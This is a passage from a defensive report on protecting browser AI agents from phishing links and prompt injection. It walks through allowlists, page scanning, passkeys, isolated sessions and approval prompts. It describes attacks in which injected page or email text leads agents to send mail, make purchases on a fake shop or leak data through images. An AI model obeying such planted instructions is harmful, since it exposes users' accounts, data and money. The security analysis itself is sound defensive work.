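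The paper recommends combining the blocklist with a check of the whole redirect chain. Its results don't show how well that works, because the defence it calls "redirect detection" did not follow redirects. That defence blocked addresses with certain endings, such as .xyz, or with words such as "collect" and "steal" in the path. It stopped every attempt, but a phisher could easily avoid those endings and words.

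A developer who uses an allowlist has to decide whether to include link-shortening services. Leaving TinyURL off the allowlist blocks all its links, most of which are harmless. The software can safely permit TinyURL only if it also requires each link's destination to be on the allowlist.

The sites on the list must also be chosen carefully. Willison (2025) discusses an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool, whose default list of permitted sites included one where anyone can set up a page to collect incoming data. A large, reputable site can pose the same problem if it hosts pages made by its users.

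A short list also gets in the way of ordinary browsing. OpenAI argues that strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them. If Dana has approved 30 harmless links in a morning, she probably won't look closely at the next one.

The approach suits agents with narrow jobs. An agent that files expense claims may need only the company's accounting system and a few travel sites, so a request for any other site is unusual enough to deserve attention. An agent that only sorts mail may not need to open links at all. *Building Browser Agents* argues for specialised agents because even a 1 percent failure rate is unacceptable in an agent with full access to someone's email and bank.

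### Scanning the page as it opens

A short link gives the phisher no advantage against software that examines the page itself, because the page's content is the same however many redirects lead to it.

Google added one such check to Chrome 137 in 2025. It uses a small language model on the user's device to look for tech support scams. PYMNTS's *Google Expands AI Tools to Combat Evolving Scam Tactics* points out that a scan in the visitor's browser can catch cloaked sites because it examines the page the visitor received.

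In October 2026, Google announced that it had moved this check to its servers for people who use Enhanced Protection. The text still comes from the visitor's browser, so the move should not make cloaking easier. *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Gemini now also looks for fake antivirus and browser update scams. It assesses which brand the page represents, what the page is for and how likely it is to be a scam. Safe Browsing then combines these assessments with the domain's reputation and other evidence.

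Chrome sends the text only if the page already shows strong signs of a scam. A careful copy of a webmail page might not show any, and the scam categories Google names don't include fake logins. Chrome has older checks for fake logins, but Dana's page could pass those too.

Google also added a milder "suspicious" warning for pages that merely resemble known malicious sites. Pages it considers dangerous still get the full red screen. *Google says Chrome’s Safe Browsing Enhanced Protection mode makes users 10x safer* (Li, 2026) reports that the milder warning appears in the address bar. If so, an agent that receives only the page's text, or a screenshot without the browser's controls, might not see it. The developer would have to pass the warning on separately and decide whether the agent should stop.

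Google says Enhanced Protection makes people ten times safer than Standard Protection, where it used to say twice as safe. Pogorelec explains that the new figure compares the average number of safety warnings shown to users of the two modes. It doesn't measure how many people lost passwords or money, and some of the extra warnings may be false alarms. People who choose Enhanced Protection may also visit different sites from those who don't.

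Ten times as many warnings could mean ten times as much phishing stopped only if Standard Protection stops 10 percent of phishing pages or less. If it stopped 20 percent, even a perfect system could stop only five times as many. Google also says the milder warnings allow it to show more warnings in total, which makes the comparison harder.

In the October 2026 test by Kaur and colleagues, Chrome at first missed more than half of the login-stealing sites. That test is a better guide to what Enhanced Protection catches, but it may not reflect all the new features, because Google gave no rollout schedule (Rijo, 2026, *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*).

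Parker described scanning during agent sessions before the move to Google's servers, and Google doesn't seem to have said whether the newer check also covers those sessions. Enhanced Protection is also optional, so an agent in Dana's Chrome would probably have this protection only if she turned it on.

Chrome's separate check for prompt injection blocks actions that follow from text written to manipulate the agent. It would not detect a legitimate-looking login form that contains no such text.

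### Credentials that work only on the genuine site

Some safeguards protect the user even if the agent opens the phishing page and is deceived by it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that developers should plan for agents being deceived. It describes a 2025 attack, disguised as a routine email about a company restructuring, that worked half the time in testing. Filters for malicious text usually miss attacks like this, so the software also has to limit the damage.

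A password manager can protect against unreported links by filling in a saved password only on the site where the user saved it. The copied webmail page's domain doesn't match the genuine one, so the password manager offers nothing. A short link can't affect this, because the password manager checks the domain of the page where the browser ends up.

When the agent pauses for Dana, she could still type the password herself, for instance into the secure form in ChatGPT's cloud browser. So a pause protects her less than a password manager that doesn't fill in the form.

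Passkeys largely remove the problem. A passkey is a secret cryptographic key, stored on the user's device or in a password manager, that proves the user's identity without being sent to the site. The browser uses it only for the domain it belongs to, so a copied page can't collect anything that would work on the real one. This also stops a phisher who immediately relays a victim's login details to the real site, a method that works against codes sent by text message. But if the company still accepts a password instead, the phisher can ask for that.

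These methods protect only logins. A fake shop can still ask for Dana's card number without imitating a site where she has an account. The methods also don't stop a page from instructing the agent to use accounts it is already logged in to.

### Fewer accounts and fewer sites

Opening unfamiliar links in a browser with no logged-in accounts reduces that risk. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) noted that the agent was a more valuable target because it worked in the user's own browser with the same data. A phishing page in a separate browser has no mailbox to exploit. But if the agent has just read Dana's email, its model may still have private information that it could put into a form or a web address. To prevent this, the developer would need to open the link in a fresh session that has neither her accounts nor her messages.

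Logged-out browsing is also useless for many tasks. An agent can't pay an invoice or change a booking without access to the account.

Chrome limits the sites an agent can use for each task. Parker describes two sets of sites, one that the agent can read and another where it can also click and type. Information can pass only to sites in the second set. A separate component, which never sees the content of web pages, must approve each new site as relevant to the task.

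If Dana asks the agent to compare flights, this should prevent a malicious travel page from sending it to her mailbox. If she asks it to deal with her email, the agent needs access to the mailbox, and an attacker could inject an instruction to send messages from it. Google's first version was also simpler than the full design and tracked only the sites where the agent can act.

Relevance to the user's request is a poor test for phishing. A phishing link about a full mailbox fits a request to deal with email, so the component might approve opening it. A short link makes the decision harder because it shows only the shortening service's domain. Parker says Chrome also vets a new site when a page moves there by itself. That should cover HTML and JavaScript redirects, but Parker does not mention server-side ones.

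*What It Is, Not What It Says* proposes a stricter way to contain injected text. Its system, INTACT, shows the model one part of a page at a time and lets each part affect only the actions that part normally allows. In tests on 1,091 real pages, 12.8 percent of attacks got past its planning stage, compared with 73.1 percent for an ordinary agent. The attacks that got through could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. INTACT disrupted 3.7 percent of tasks.

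That could help when an agent finds a malicious short link in an advertisement or another company's widget on an honest site. It wouldn't protect the agent on the phishing page itself, because the design assumes the site's owner is honest.

### Asking the user first

The user can also act as a final check. Chrome's agent asks the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with Google Password Manager. It also tries to pause before making a purchase or sending a message.

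The rule for sensitive sites uses a fixed list, so it may not apply to an imitation bank on a new domain. The pause before a payment matters more because it can work on an unknown site. It could have stopped Comet's purchases from Guardio's fake shop.

Exceptions to approval requirements can create security gaps. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and Willison reports that these emails could include images that leaked data to an attacker when the user viewed them.

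Lan and colleagues argue that asking users to approve every request would remove much of the benefit of an agent, and that users often can't tell whether a technical-sounding request is legitimate. Cat Wu of Anthropic, quoted by Willison, goes further and claims that the automatic mode of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, carries far less risk of prompt injection and data theft than the average human reviewer. Wu is assessing the company's own product, and most people find programming commands harder to judge than a purchase.

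An approval request that shows only "Open this link?" and a short address gives Dana little to judge. She has a better chance of judging the link correctly if the request shows the destination's full domain and a notice that the password manager has no login for it, and if such requests appear only a few times a week.

### Dana's link with every safeguard in place

Suppose Dana's agent has all of these safeguards when the email arrives at 9:10. The software expands the link a minute later and finds the copied login page on its new domain. Neither address is on the blocklist or in the public index, so the software holds the link.

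Delaying the link might not be enough. If the software held it for four hours, it would check the blocklist again at 13:11, 49 minutes before the operator listed the page. A five-hour wait would have worked. If Dana is in a hurry, the software can show her the destination and let her decide, but she may well approve it because the email seems to come from her IT department.

The agent then opens the page in a browser with no logged-in accounts. Chrome's scan might recognise the page as an imitation. If it doesn't, the password manager still finds no matching login and a passkey won't work there, so the phisher gets the password only if Dana types it in herself.

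The same safeguards work less well against a fake shop. Suppose the agent is looking for a cheap coat and finds a short link to the shop in a public post:

| Safeguard | Dana's email link | Short link to a fake shop |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding the link | Reveals a domain unrelated to the company | Reveals an unfamiliar shop, which is normal when looking for bargains |
| Index of public addresses | Holds the link | Lets it through if the crawler has recorded it |
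| Scanning the page | May recognise a copied login page | Less likely to help, since Chrome first warned about only 12.5 percent of online purchase scams in October 2026 |
| Site-bound credentials | Protect the login unless Dana types her password | Do not protect a card number |
| User approval | Shows Dana the wrong domain | Shows a price and a shop name that may look genuine |

Even if every safeguard works, Dana could approve the purchase and lose her money. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer limits the refunds they can give because some customers will lie. A developer could similarly give the agent a payment card with a low spending limit. The shop might still cheat Dana out of the price of a coat, but it couldn't empty her account.
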